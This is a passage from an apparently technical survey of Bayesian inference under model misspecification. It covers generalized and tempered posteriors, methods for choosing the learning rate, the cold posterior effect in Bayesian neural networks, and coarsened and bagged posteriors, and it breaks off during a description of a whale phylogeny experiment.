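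Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, asks which of the standard arguments for Bayesian inference still hold when every candidate model is false. One argument for using probabilities is that, for any set of numbers that aren't probabilities, some set of probabilities is certain to be closer to the ideal. This argument works equally well if the ideal is to give 1 to the best candidate instead of the true one. The arguments for Bayes' rule don't apply to measures of evidence other than the likelihood, because they need the prior and the likelihood to form a joint distribution. Vassend derives two possible rules from other assumptions. One multiplies each prior by a score for the evidence and rescales the results, as Bayes' rule does. The other adds the score to each prior and shifts the results until they sum to one, setting some of them to zero.

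Even a correct probability that a model is the best candidate would be little guide to how good that model is, as the earlier example of 95 heads in 100 tosses showed.

### Supposing that the model is true

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, treats all the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis as hypothetical. A candidate's posterior is the degree of belief someone would have in it if they supposed that one of the candidates described the system correctly. Likelihoods are easy to read this way. Someone who supposes that a coin lands heads 40% of the time, independently on each toss, will give two heads in a row a probability of 0.16, whatever they think of the actual coin. The supposition doesn't determine the priors, and Sprenger accepts several ways of choosing them.

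For the two coins, this reading gives the same 96% as Bayes' rule. That is the probability the analyst should hold if someone reliable told them that the coin was one of the two. Sprenger adds that this probability doesn't commit anyone to a bet. He compares the analyst to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball without air resistance and then corrects the answer by judgment. He leaves open how to make that correction in general, which is the main question for a decision maker.

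Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that Sprenger's account conflates hypothetical and subjunctive supposition, and fails once they are separated. If the analyst supposes hypothetically that the coin is in fact one of the two candidates, the 54 heads are evidence about which one, and the answer is 96%. The subjunctive question is which candidate the coin would have been if it had been just different enough to match one of them. That depends on which candidate is nearer to the actual coin, so the answer is 79% for someone who began with all probabilities of heads equally likely. Vassend argues that the counterfactual reading is equivalent to his own, which seems right for the subjunctive question but not for the hypothetical one.

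### Updating as an optimization

Another defense drops the idea that the posterior is the probability of anything being true. In 1988, the economist Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule as an optimal way to process information. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, extended the approach to parameters that needn't define a probability model, such as a median. The analyst chooses a loss ℓ(θ, y), which measures how badly the value θ fits the data, and then looks for the distribution Q over θ that minimizes

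Σ Q(θ) ℓ(θ, y) + KL(Q ‖ p)

where p is the prior. With log loss, this is the same trade-off between fit and closeness to the prior that explained earlier why the posterior ends up on a single candidate. To find the minimum, write ℓ as −log exp(−ℓ) and combine the logarithms:

Σ Q(θ) log { Q(θ) / [p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, y))] } = KL(Q ‖ Q*) − log Z

Q*(θ) = p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, y)) / Z

Z is the sum of p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, y)) over all θ. It doesn't depend on Q, so the minimum is at Q = Q*, the generalized or Gibbs posterior. If the loss is the log loss, exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood and Q* is the ordinary posterior.

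For the 54 heads and 46 tails, keeping even odds gives a total of 71.36. Putting all the probability on the 0.6 coin lowers the average loss but adds a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 70.43. The total is lowest, at 70.39, with 96% of the probability on the 0.6 coin.

The KL penalty follows from a coherence requirement. Updating on one batch of data and then another must give the same result as updating on both together. Q* meets this requirement when the losses on the two batches, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, add, because exp(−ℓ₁) × exp(−ℓ₂) = exp(−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)). Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL guarantees coherence. Vassend replies that Bissiri and colleagues had little philosophical reason to start from that family, which leaves out most of the divergences that the accuracy arguments use.

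The requirement ensures that nobody can change the conclusion by splitting up the data differently. It doesn't make the conclusion accurate, since a false model gives the same 96% whether the data are processed in one batch or ten. It is also optional. McLatchie and colleagues give it up to get better forecasts, and their posterior can't be updated from the previous one and the new data alone. Jewson concludes that the posterior remains valid under misspecification provided one agrees with the objective, but that for a general loss it isn't guaranteed to be a meaningful measure of uncertainty. For example, doubling the loss makes the posterior narrower without changing which value fits best, so the analyst also has to choose a learning rate.

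*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which follows from a joint probability model, from a decision posterior, which is a rule for spreading weight over options. A loss ℓ(θ, y) gives a belief posterior only if it is the log loss of some probability model, apart from its scale and terms that depend only on the data. The test is whether the total of exp(−wℓ(θ, y)) over all possible data y is the same for every θ, where w is the learning rate. With w = 1, the loss |y − θ|, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution, passes because the total is always 2. The loss y²/(2σ²) for an unknown σ fails because the total grows with σ.

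They also show that someone who ranked distributions by expected loss alone would put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest loss. In a decision posterior, the spread comes from the penalty for moving away from the prior, so on that reading the 4% left on the 0.4 coin is not the probability that 0.4 is right.

Comparing models also becomes harder. Adding a constant to every candidate's loss leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales Z, the quantity that serves as a model's evidence in an ordinary Bayes factor. Two analysts with identical posteriors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model the data support. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' forecasts instead.

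### Models as tools to test and replace

George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need two kinds of inference, one to estimate quantities while provisionally accepting a model and another to criticize the model. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, develop a similar view and reject the idea that science works by raising and lowering the probabilities of theories. In their account, a Bayesian analyst works out what a model implies, tests those implications against data, and revises the model if it fails. They place this checking outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which they blame for encouraging researchers to fit and compare models without checking them.

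This view describes good statistical practice better than the others. It easily handles the case of 95 heads in 100 tosses, because any reasonable check rejects both coins. The case of 54 heads is harder because a 0.6 coin gives 54 or fewer heads in about 13% of runs of 100 tosses, so an ordinary check would pass and leave the false 96% posterior in place. If a check does fail, someone who has to decide today still has no probability to act on.

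### Leaving room for an unnamed alternative

An analyst could instead reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the named candidates is true. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a version of this approach, called open-minded Bayesianism, in 2016. But the catch-all hypothesis does not specify a probability for the data, so it has no likelihood.

Suppose the two-coin analyst reserves 10% for the catch-all and splits the rest evenly between the candidates. If the catch-all stands for a fair coin, 54 heads in 100 tosses raise its probability to about 25%. If it stands for a coin whose probability of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, its probability falls to about 5%. A hypothesis made up after the tosses to predict their exact sequence would have a likelihood of 1 and take nearly all the probability. The analyst can't calculate the catch-all's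 posterior without specifying what it predicts, which would turn it into a specific hypothesis instead of a catch-all.

The odds between the two named coins stay at 25.6 to 1 whatever the likelihood of the catch-all. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) makes this point about adding any new model, a step that the statistician Dennis Lindley called extending the conversation. Reserving probability for a catch-all lowers the candidates' total probability but doesn't correct false certainty about which of them is better. Sprenger adds that someone who knows the model is false should give the catch-all all the probability, which brings back the original puzzle.

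*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes using a class that already contains every reasonable hypothesis, so that no catch-all is needed. Each hypothesis H has the prior weight 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes H. A hypothesis with the data written into it needs a long program, so it starts with a low weight. But no algorithm can calculate K(H) in general, so this prior can't be used directly.

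### A guarantee that needs no true candidate

One justification survives without any assumption about the truth. The probability that the whole mixture of candidates gives to the data is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

Σ p(θ′) p(y | θ′) ≥ p(θ) p(y | θ)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log Σ p(θ′) p(y | θ′) ≤ −log p(y | θ) + log(1/p(θ))

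As with the regression models, the left side is the total log loss of the mixture's one-step-ahead forecasts. On every possible sequence of data, that total exceeds the total for any candidate θ by at most log(1/p(θ)).

With two equally weighted coins, the margin is log 2, or 0.69 nats. On the 54 heads and 46 tails, the mixture's total log loss is 70.39 and the 0.6 coin's is 69.73, a difference of 0.66. With a million equally weighted candidates, the margin is 13.8 nats, which is negligible over 10,000 observations. A single value of a continuous parameter has no prior weight, so the argument has to use small regions of values instead, and the margin typically grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For a forecaster who will be judged by log loss against the candidates, this is a good reason to update by Bayes' rule, even if the forecaster believes none of them.

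The bound doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the two-coin forecasts for heads are mostly close to 0.4 or 0.6, although heads come up half the time. Their total log loss stays within 0.69 nats of the better candidate's, but always forecasting one half would typically give a loss almost 200 nats lower. The bound also doesn't guarantee a trustworthy posterior over parameters. In the earlier classification problem, the mixture had a lower log loss than the good classifier, while the posterior gave that classifier almost no probability.

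Forecasts of rare events can be the worst affected, because rare events contribute little to the total log loss. Suppose a station uses Bayesian updating on two candidate models to issue daily forecasts of rain and, independently, of earthquakes. The true chances are 50% for rain and 1 in 1,000 for an earthquake. The first candidate has the right chance of rain but puts an earthquake at 1 in a million. The second is right about earthquakes but puts rain at 57%. Over 10,000 days with 5,000 wet days and 10 earthquakes, the first candidate's log loss is about 99 nats lower than the second's on rain and about 59 nats higher on earthquakes. Starting from even odds, the posterior favors the first by about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The station's total log loss is within 0.69 nats of the better candidate's, as the bound guarantees, but its forecast for an earthquake tomorrow is too low by a factor of a thousand.

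## Tempered posteriors: giving the data less weight, or more

A tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior with one extra number in it. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power w, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

p_w(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ)ʷ / Σ p(θ′) p(y | θ′)ʷ

Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting w = 0 makes the posterior equal the prior whatever the data are. Values in between give a flatter posterior than ordinary Bayes, and values above 1 give a sharper one. Statisticians worried about false certainty usually want w below 1, but neural network researchers have often had better forecasts with w far above 1.

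### The learning rate as a sample size

The log likelihood of n observations is n times their average log likelihood, so multiplying it by w has the same effect as replacing the n observations with wn observations that have the same average log likelihood. In the two-coin example with w = 1/2, 54 heads and 46 tails count as 27 heads and 23 tails, and the posterior probability of the 0.6 coin falls from 96% to 84%. With w = 1/4, it falls to 69%.

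In large samples, tempering changes the posterior variance from H⁻¹/n to H⁻¹/(wn), while the real variance of the estimate stays at H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. With one parameter, the two variances are equal when w = H/J. For the normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, w is 1/4, which doubles the posterior's standard deviation and restores 95% coverage. For the series of readings with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbors, w should be 1/19.

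Different parameters may need different values of w. Suppose an analyst estimates the means of two independent quantities and assumes a variance of 1 for both, when the true variances are 4 and 1/4. The first mean needs w = 1/4 and the second needs w = 4. Setting w to 1/4 makes the second interval four times too wide, and setting it to 4 cuts the coverage of the first interval to 38%. According to *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025), a single w can match the whole covariance matrix only if J is proportional to H. Otherwise the analyst must calibrate one chosen quantity or correct the posterior draws with a matrix.

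### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen choose w by how well the tempered posterior forecasts. Their SafeBayes method tries a grid of values, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8). For each value, the analyst goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations, and calculates the average log loss of its candidates on observation i. SafeBayes selects the w with the smallest total:

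Σᵢ E[−log p(yᵢ | θ)], with θ drawn from the tempered posterior after i − 1 observations

SafeBayes computes the log loss of each candidate separately and then averages the losses. The more obvious choice, the log loss of the averaged forecast, −log E[p(yᵢ | θ)], tends to select a w close to 1, because it gives good scores to the mixtures of bad candidates that misled ordinary Bayes in the regression example. For a fair coin, it would score an even mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 coins as well as the truth. Under SafeBayes the mixture has no such advantage, because each coin is scored on its own. The two scores are nearly equal once the posterior has concentrated, so SafeBayes lowers w mainly when the posterior is still spread out.

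A lower w helps in such cases because it weakens the likelihood without changing the prior. In the earlier classification problem, w = 1/2 raises the good classifier's likelihood from about 2^(−0.72n) to 2^(−0.36n), which exceeds the lucky classifier's prior weight of 2^(−0.6n).

Wu and Martin describe the theory behind this. The tempered posterior is also the ordinary posterior for a different, hypothetical class of models:

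g(y) × [p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*)]ʷ

Here g is the true distribution and θ* is the least-wrong value. The expression equals g at θ = θ*, so this class contains the truth. But its members are probability models only if none has a total probability above 1, which requires a small enough w. For a fair coin and candidates of 0.4 and 0.7, w has to be below about 0.34. For the two-coin example, where the candidates tie, no positive w is small enough.

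On the regression problem with noise-free points, SafeBayes soon settled on the right number of predictors. It needed about twice as many observations to reach the same prediction error as in a test with a correct model, which is the best one could expect when half the points carry little information. Doubling the maximum number of predictors to 100 hardly affected it. In the polynomial version it chose a w of about 0.4. When the model was correct, it usually did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. A 2012 proof shows that SafeBayes finds the best candidate in general, but the proof applies to an average of the posteriors from every sample size so far, and it requires a limit on the ratio between any two candidates' likelihoods.

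### Matching information or coverage

SafeBayes is not designed to produce correct interval widths. In the variance-4 example with a flat prior, raising w narrows the posterior without moving its center. SafeBayes therefore selects the largest value on its grid, 1, which leaves the interval too narrow.

Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2017 to match the information in an observation. They measure how much one observation changes the prior, using the squared difference between the slopes of the log prior and the log posterior. Tempering multiplies this gain by w². They then choose w so that the average gain on the real data equals the gain that ordinary Bayes would expect if the fitted model were true:

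w = √(average gain on data from the fitted model / average gain on the real data)

In the variance-4 example, this gives w = √[(1 + D)/(4 + D)], where D is the prior's average squared distance from the estimate. Even with D = 0, w is 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the interval covers the mean about 83% of the time in large samples. As the prior spreads out, w approaches 1.

Simon Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) choose w so that, in large samples, the tempered posterior carries the same total information as the loss-likelihood bootstrap, the random-reweighting method mentioned earlier:

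w = tr(HJ⁻¹H) / tr(H)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter this is H/J, the correct value. With several, the parameters that the data determine best dominate the sum. For the two means above, it gives w = 2.1, and coverage of the first mean falls to 50%, below the 67% of ordinary Bayes.

Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin (2019) aim directly at coverage with their generalized posterior calibration (GPC) algorithm. It treats the dataset as if it were the whole population:

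1. Draw many bootstrap datasets from the original data.
2. For the current w, compute a 95% credible set from each one.
3. Count how many of these sets contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Lower w if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above 95%, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

*Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) reduces the computation by replacing the repeated refitting with two fits. The analyst first fits a posterior with any reasonable w, computes the posterior variance of the quantity of interest, and estimates its real sampling variance with the infinitesimal jackknife. The new w is the starting w multiplied by the ratio of the posterior variance to the sampling variance. In the variance-4 example, a starting w of 1 gives a posterior variance of 1/n and a sampling variance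 of 4/n, so the new w is 1/4. Any other starting value leads to the same answer. In Tanaka's simulations, GPC typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 bootstrap fits. The two-fit method gave intervals of similar length, with coverage generally near 95%, though coverage fell short when estimating quantiles from small samples.

Another proposal is to use the smallest w for which the fitted model passes a check against the data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this fails in normal models with a known variance and a flat prior. The check compares the scatter of the real data around the fitted mean with the scatter that the untempered model would produce, and neither depends on w. In the variance-4 example, the check therefore gives the same result for every w and can't be used to choose one.

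### How the methods compare

Wu and Martin tested the four older methods on the same simulated data. In their example of a normal model with the wrong variance, GPC and the bootstrap-matching rule of Lyddon and colleagues kept 95% coverage throughout. Coverage under SafeBayes and under Holmes and Walker's rule fell as the assumed variance moved further from the true variance.

Three harder tests used 500 to 1,000 datasets for each sample size. In the first, a linear regression with four coefficients assumed equal noise everywhere, but the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the bottom 5% of values of one predictor, 0.1 for the middle 90% and 1 for the top 5%. In the second, the noise followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The third estimated how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient is more likely than not to report feeling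 better. It used a logistic curve, but the true curve had another shape. The table gives the coverage of 95% credible sets in the most severe version of each test.

| Method | Unequal noise, n = 100 | Unequal noise, n = 400 | Heavy tails, n = 100 | Heavy tails, n = 400 | Wrong curve, n = 100 | Wrong curve, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC | 98% | 95% | 97% | 96% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 97% | 96% | 75% | 29% |
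| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 96% | 96% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 81% | 89% | 73% | 24% |

GPC did best in the first test, with an average w of about 0.54. Lyddon and colleagues' rule gave an average w of 2.45 with 100 observations, which made an already overconfident posterior more overconfident. Some of this was probably sampling error in J, since the rule's average w fell to 1.25 with 400 observations.

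In the third test, every method failed, and more data made the failure worse. The logistic curve's least-wrong threshold differs from the true one, so the posterior narrows around the wrong value, and tempering hardly moves its center. A posterior based on the number of misclassified patients, instead of the logistic likelihood, did target the true threshold. Its intervals covered that threshold 93% to 97% of the time with GPC, but only 59% to 83% of the time with SafeBayes, which chose a w close to 1. Of the four methods, GPC is the safest choice for getting correct intervals, although Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it works in general.

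### What tempering leaves unchanged

With a fixed w, the posterior still concentrates on a single wrong candidate. The odds between two candidates grow roughly as exp(wn × gap) instead of exp(n × gap), so with w = 1/4, reaching the same certainty takes four times as much data. For a fair coin with candidate heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, an even split of 1,000 tosses gives odds of about 18 million to 1 for 0.4 when w = 1/4, compared with 10²⁹ to 1 when w = 1.

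When two models are equally wrong, a fixed w below 1 delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it. In the two-coin example with w = 1/4, a posterior probability above 0.99 requires a lead of 46 heads or tails instead of 12. About 72% of runs have such a lead after 16,000 tosses, roughly the share that reaches 0.99 under ordinary Bayes after 1,000. w would have to shrink as the data accumulate to stop the posterior from concentrating, as it does in coarsened posteriors.

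Tempering also has little effect on forecasts once the posterior is narrow. In the variance-4 example, the forecast for the next measurement is normal with variance 1 + 1/(wn). With 100 observations, that is 1.01 for w = 1 and 1.04 for w = 1/4, but the true variance is 4. The 95% forecast interval contains the next measurement 67% of the time with w = 1 and 68% with w = 1/4, even though w = 1/4 exactly corrects the interval for the mean. In 2021, Wu and Martin proposed tempering each candidate's forecast as well as the posterior. In this example, that would fix the problem by giving each candidate's forecast a variance of 4.

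*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. As the sample grows, the forecasts for all values of w within any fixed range that excludes zero and infinity converge on the forecast of the single best-fitting candidate. The theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates and that similar parameter values give similar forecasts, but not that the model is correct. In simulations with w between 0.01 and 100, accuracy was almost the same over a wide range of w, even at moderate sample sizes. Choosing w by cross-validation was therefore unstable, and in small samples it mostly selected one of the two extremes, ignoring either the data or the prior.

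Small samples are an exception. If a coin lands tails on each of its first few tosses, the best-fitting candidate gives heads a probability of zero, and a posterior with any finite w would forecast better. McLatchie and colleagues found that w could still matter for some datasets of 100 coin tosses. SafeBayes's success in regression is consistent with the theorem, because the posterior in that case had not yet concentrated on the best candidate.

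### Neural networks that forecast better with w above 1

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its parameters and averages its forecasts over the posterior instead of using one trained network. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested such networks on sorting small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and on judging whether film reviews were positive. They varied a temperature T, which works like 1/w. On the photographs, the ordinary posterior at T = 1 did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy and log loss improved at temperatures below 1/10, and the average at T = 1/10,000 still beat the single network. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2, where T = 0.01 amounts to counting every review 100 times.

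This became known as the cold posterior effect. Several earlier papers had reported good results with low temperatures, and at least two had used them by accident because of errors in the code. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that a Bayesian network learning to play simple video games scored better at lower temperatures. One might expect accurate uncertainty estimates to help in such games, since the player has to decide what to explore.

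Wenzel and colleagues tempered the whole posterior, including the prior:

p_T(θ | y) ∝ [p(y | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

Tempering both the prior and the likelihood differs from tempering the likelihood alone. Suppose the prior for a mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and ten measurements with variance 1 average 1.0. The ordinary posterior has a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 1/11. Raising only the likelihood to the power 10 moves the mean to 0.99 and reduces the variance to 1/101, because the data now have more weight relative to the prior. Raising both to the power 10 leaves the mean at 0.91 and reduces the variance to 1/110. The difference is negligible in large samples, but a neural network can have more parameters than training examples, so its prior may matter a great deal.

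### Competing explanations for the cold posterior effect

One explanation is that the labels are cleaner than the model assumes. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors imply many ambiguous or mistaken labels, while people prepared benchmarks like CIFAR-10 carefully. Each label is then stronger evidence than the model assumes. The normal model has the same problem when it assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 1/4, and setting w = 4 corrects it.

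Data augmentation may also explain the cold posterior effect. Training programs often flip or shift each image at random, which produces many variants that the likelihood still counts as one observation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a more exact simulation that required far more computation, and concluded that the effect was largely an artifact of augmentation and that cold posteriors could even hurt performance. But the film-review experiment showed the effect without augmentation, and Seth Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that it could persist even when the likelihood treated augmentation properly.

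The effect may also come from the prior. Wenzel and colleagues found that a typical network drawn from their prior put nearly all the photographs into the same few categories. That is an implausible starting assumption, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. In 2022 Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors improved forecasts and weakened the effect in some networks.

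*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these explanations through underfitting, where the posterior gives too much weight to networks that fit even the training data poorly. It proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits, but it does not explain why a given network underfits.

Researchers also disagree about whether a cold posterior is still Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) calls the effect unsurprising, because someone who believes the model is misspecified should not want its ordinary posterior. The 2024 paper argues that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of that claim. Adlam and colleagues found an exact equivalence for one kind of regression but no direct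 equivalence for classification.

The effect can appear even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the popular mean-field approximation, which treats all parameters as independent in the posterior. Take a linear model with two predictors that are always equal in the data. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but provide no information about their difference. With 100 observations, noise of variance 1 and standard normal priors, the exact variance of the sum is 2/201. The mean-field approximation can't represent coefficients that are individually uncertain but have a precisely determined sum, so it gives 2/101, about twice as much. Forecasts for new data in which the predictors are again equal depend only on the sum, so they are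 too uncertain, and T = 1/2 almost exactly corrects them. If the two predictors had opposite values in new data, the approximation would be far too confident and would need a temperature above 1.

This can't be the full explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use the mean-field approximation. In small networks with data simulated from the model itself, their sampling method agreed with a more exact one, and both forecast best at T = 1.

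By November 2026, the evidence pointed to several causes of the cold posterior effect, and their importance depends on how researchers compute the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods, using up to four families of priors, on three image datasets without data augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The effect was pronounced for mean-field methods and weaker for groups of networks that training pushes apart. Switching between prior families made little difference. The prior may still contribute to the effect, because all the priors tested were simple ones with fixed settings, and heavy-tailed priors had helped in 2022 with a more accurate sampling method. Cheng and colleagues suggest that practitioners choose the approximation method first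 and then tune the temperature on held-out data.

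## Coarsened and bagged posteriors

A fixed learning rate below 1 only delays overconfidence, because the total weight of the data still grows with the sample size. Coarsening caps that weight. Bagging averages the posteriors from many datasets resampled from the original. Both methods are meant to produce conclusions that a small change in the data would not overturn.

### Conditioning on data close to the real data

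Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that some candidate model in the class generates ideal data, but the analyst sees only a version slightly distorted by recording errors or changing conditions. A coarsened posterior conditions on the ideal data lying within a distance R of the recorded data, whereas the standard posterior treats the two as identical. The analyst rarely knows R, so R is given a prior, usually an exponential distribution with rate a. R then has mean 1/a, and the probability that it exceeds r is exp(−ar).

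If KL divergence (also called relative entropy) measures the distance, the result is approximately a tempered posterior whose learning rate depends on the sample size. A coin shows why. Let x be the recorded share of heads and X the ideal share. When both are near one half, the KL divergence between them is about 2(x − X)², and the probability that the tolerance exceeds it is exp(−2a(x − X)²). This is a normal curve with variance 1/(4a). The ideal share X also varies around the coin's true probability θ, with variance of about 1/(4n). Averaging over the unseen X adds the two variances, so the coarsened likelihood is a normal curve in x − θ with variance 1/(4n) + 1/(4a). The ordinary likelihood has variance 1/(4n). Raising a normal curve to the power w divides its variance by w, so the two match when

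w = (1/n) / (1/n + 1/a) = a/(a + n)

The n observations then count as wn = an/(a + n) observations, which is close to n in small samples but never reaches a. With a = 100, a thousand tosses count as 91 and a million count as just under 100.

The same argument works for any finite number of outcomes. For continuous data it is heuristic, but Miller and Dunson prove that the approximation is good when n is much larger or much smaller than a. The analyst never has to calculate the distance, because the part that is hard to estimate is the same for every candidate and cancels.

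### Choosing the tolerance

In large samples, a determines how certain the posterior can become. Sometimes the analyst can choose it from a rough idea of the distortion. For a coin, a shift of ε in the share of heads corresponds to a divergence of about 2ε², which suggests a = 1/(2ε²). Miller and Dunson test whether a coin is fair while allowing for a shift of two percentage points, so a is 1,250. If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair eventually falls to nearly zero, but the coarsened probability levels off at about 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened probability falls below 1%.

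A rule of thumb is to set *a* to the number of observations needed to detect the distortions worth ignoring. When that number is unknown, Miller and Dunson compute the posterior for many values of *a* and plot how well it fits against how complex a model it favors. If the fit improves quickly and then levels off while complexity keeps rising, they choose the value of *a* at the bend. On a million tosses with 51% heads, the bend was at about 2,500, and values from 1,200 to 4,000 gave similar results. With 75% heads there was no bend, which suggests not coarsening at all.

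### Counting clusters and sorting cells

Coarsening works well for estimating the number of groups in data. Miller and Dunson mixed two or four normal distributions, distorted the result slightly, and drew samples of up to 20,000 points. As the samples grew, the number of sizable groups in the ordinary posterior kept rising. The coarsened posterior, with a = 800 for two groups and a = 2,000 for four, strongly supported the right number at every sample size.

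Miller and Dunson then sorted blood cells from transplant patients. Machines measure several properties of each cell, and experts mark out the cell populations by hand, but no standard distribution describes the shape of these populations. In one sample of 23,377 cells, the expert found three populations, while the ordinary posterior typically had 13 sizable clusters. They chose a = 200 using six samples and tested it on six others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, ordinary Bayes averaged 0.53 (range 0.45 to 0.62) and coarsening averaged 0.91 (range 0.67 to 0.998).

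Raising *a* to 500 increased the weakest coarsened result from 0.67 to 0.94, so one value did not suit all the samples. Tuning *a* also required expert labels, which someone exploring a new kind of data would not have.

Miller and Dunson simulated a time series in which each value depended on the previous four, and added a small wave that the models could not represent. With enough data, the ordinary posterior favored models with far more than four past values. Under Bayes' rule, the penalty for each extra parameter grows with log n, but the gain from fitting the wave grows with n and eventually exceeds it. With a = 250, the ceiling stopped this gain from growing, and the posterior continued to favor four.

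### Averaging over resampled datasets

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Miller and Dunson (2015) suggested that one might approximate a coarsened posterior by combining the posteriors from random subsets of the data. Bagging does something similar. Biologists tried it on evolutionary trees in the early 2000s, and Peter Bühlmann named it BayesBag in 2014. The procedure has four steps:

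1. Draw M observations at random, with replacement, from the N in the dataset.
2. Compute the ordinary posterior as if this resample were the real data.
3. Repeat B times, often 50 to 100.
4. Average the B posteriors.

*Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) justifies averaging posteriors over resampled datasets using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Under this rule, someone who knew the true distribution of datasets, but had not seen a particular one, would average the posterior over that distribution. Bagging uses the resamples to approximate that distribution.

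For a parameter, the bagged variance is the average variance within the B posteriors plus the variance of their means. In large samples, with H and J as before, it is

(H⁻¹ + H⁻¹JH⁻¹)/M

The first term is the model's own estimate of uncertainty, and the second is the sandwich variance. In the example where the model assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, full-size resamples (M = N) give a variance of 5/N, compared with the correct 4/N. The 95% interval is therefore slightly too wide and covers the mean 97% of the time, while the ordinary Bayesian interval covers it 67% of the time.

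If the model is correct, full-size resamples double the variance, and M = 2N restores it. But M = 2N would cut coverage in the variance-4 example to 88%. The analyst can estimate a suitable size by bagging once with M = N and then setting

M = N × v*/(v* − v)

where v is the ordinary posterior variance and v* the bagged one. In the example this gives 1.25N, which makes the bagged variance exactly 4/N.

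Huggins and Miller also propose a test of reproducibility that does not depend on what the parameter means. If two independent datasets each give a valid 95% interval for the same quantity, both intervals contain it with probability at least 0.95², so they must overlap at least 90% of the time. If the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 25, ordinary intervals overlap only 42% of the time, while bagged ones with M = N overlap more than 99% of the time. The test can expose a bad method but doesn't catch all of them, since an analyst who reported the same interval whatever the data would always pass.

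### Bagging equally wrong models

When two models are equally wrong, ordinary Bayes usually gives one a posterior probability close to 1 and the other close to 0. Huggins and Miller (2020) prove in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that, with M = N, the bagged probability of either model is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The two-coin example shows why the bagged probability is roughly uniform from one dataset to the next. Across datasets, the surplus of heads over tails varies around zero with a standard deviation of √N. Across resamples of one dataset, it varies around that dataset's own surplus with nearly the same standard deviation. When N is large, the posterior from each resample puts almost all its probability on one coin, so the bagged probability of the coin biased toward heads is about the share of resamples with more heads than tails.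 That share is about Φ(surplus/√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the surplus is the original dataset's. Since surplus/√N is approximately standard normal across datasets, the share is approximately uniform.

Smaller resamples give less confident posteriors. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the bagged probability converges to one half, whatever the two models' prior weights. Huggins and Miller suggest M = N^0.95 by default and N^0.75 when the models are clearly poor and data are plentiful.

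Bagging can still favor a better model. If the average log odds in favor of the better model equal two standard deviations, ordinary Bayes gives the worse model a posterior probability near 1 in about 2% of large datasets, while bagging with M = N gives it a probability above 90% in only about 0.05% of them.

### The whale experiment

Huggins and Miller tested bagging on Yang's whale dataset, which covers 13 whale species and a hippopotamus. They fitted five models of evolution, four for DNA and one for proteins. For each pair of models, they compared the sets of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability and measured how much probability the two posteriors shared.

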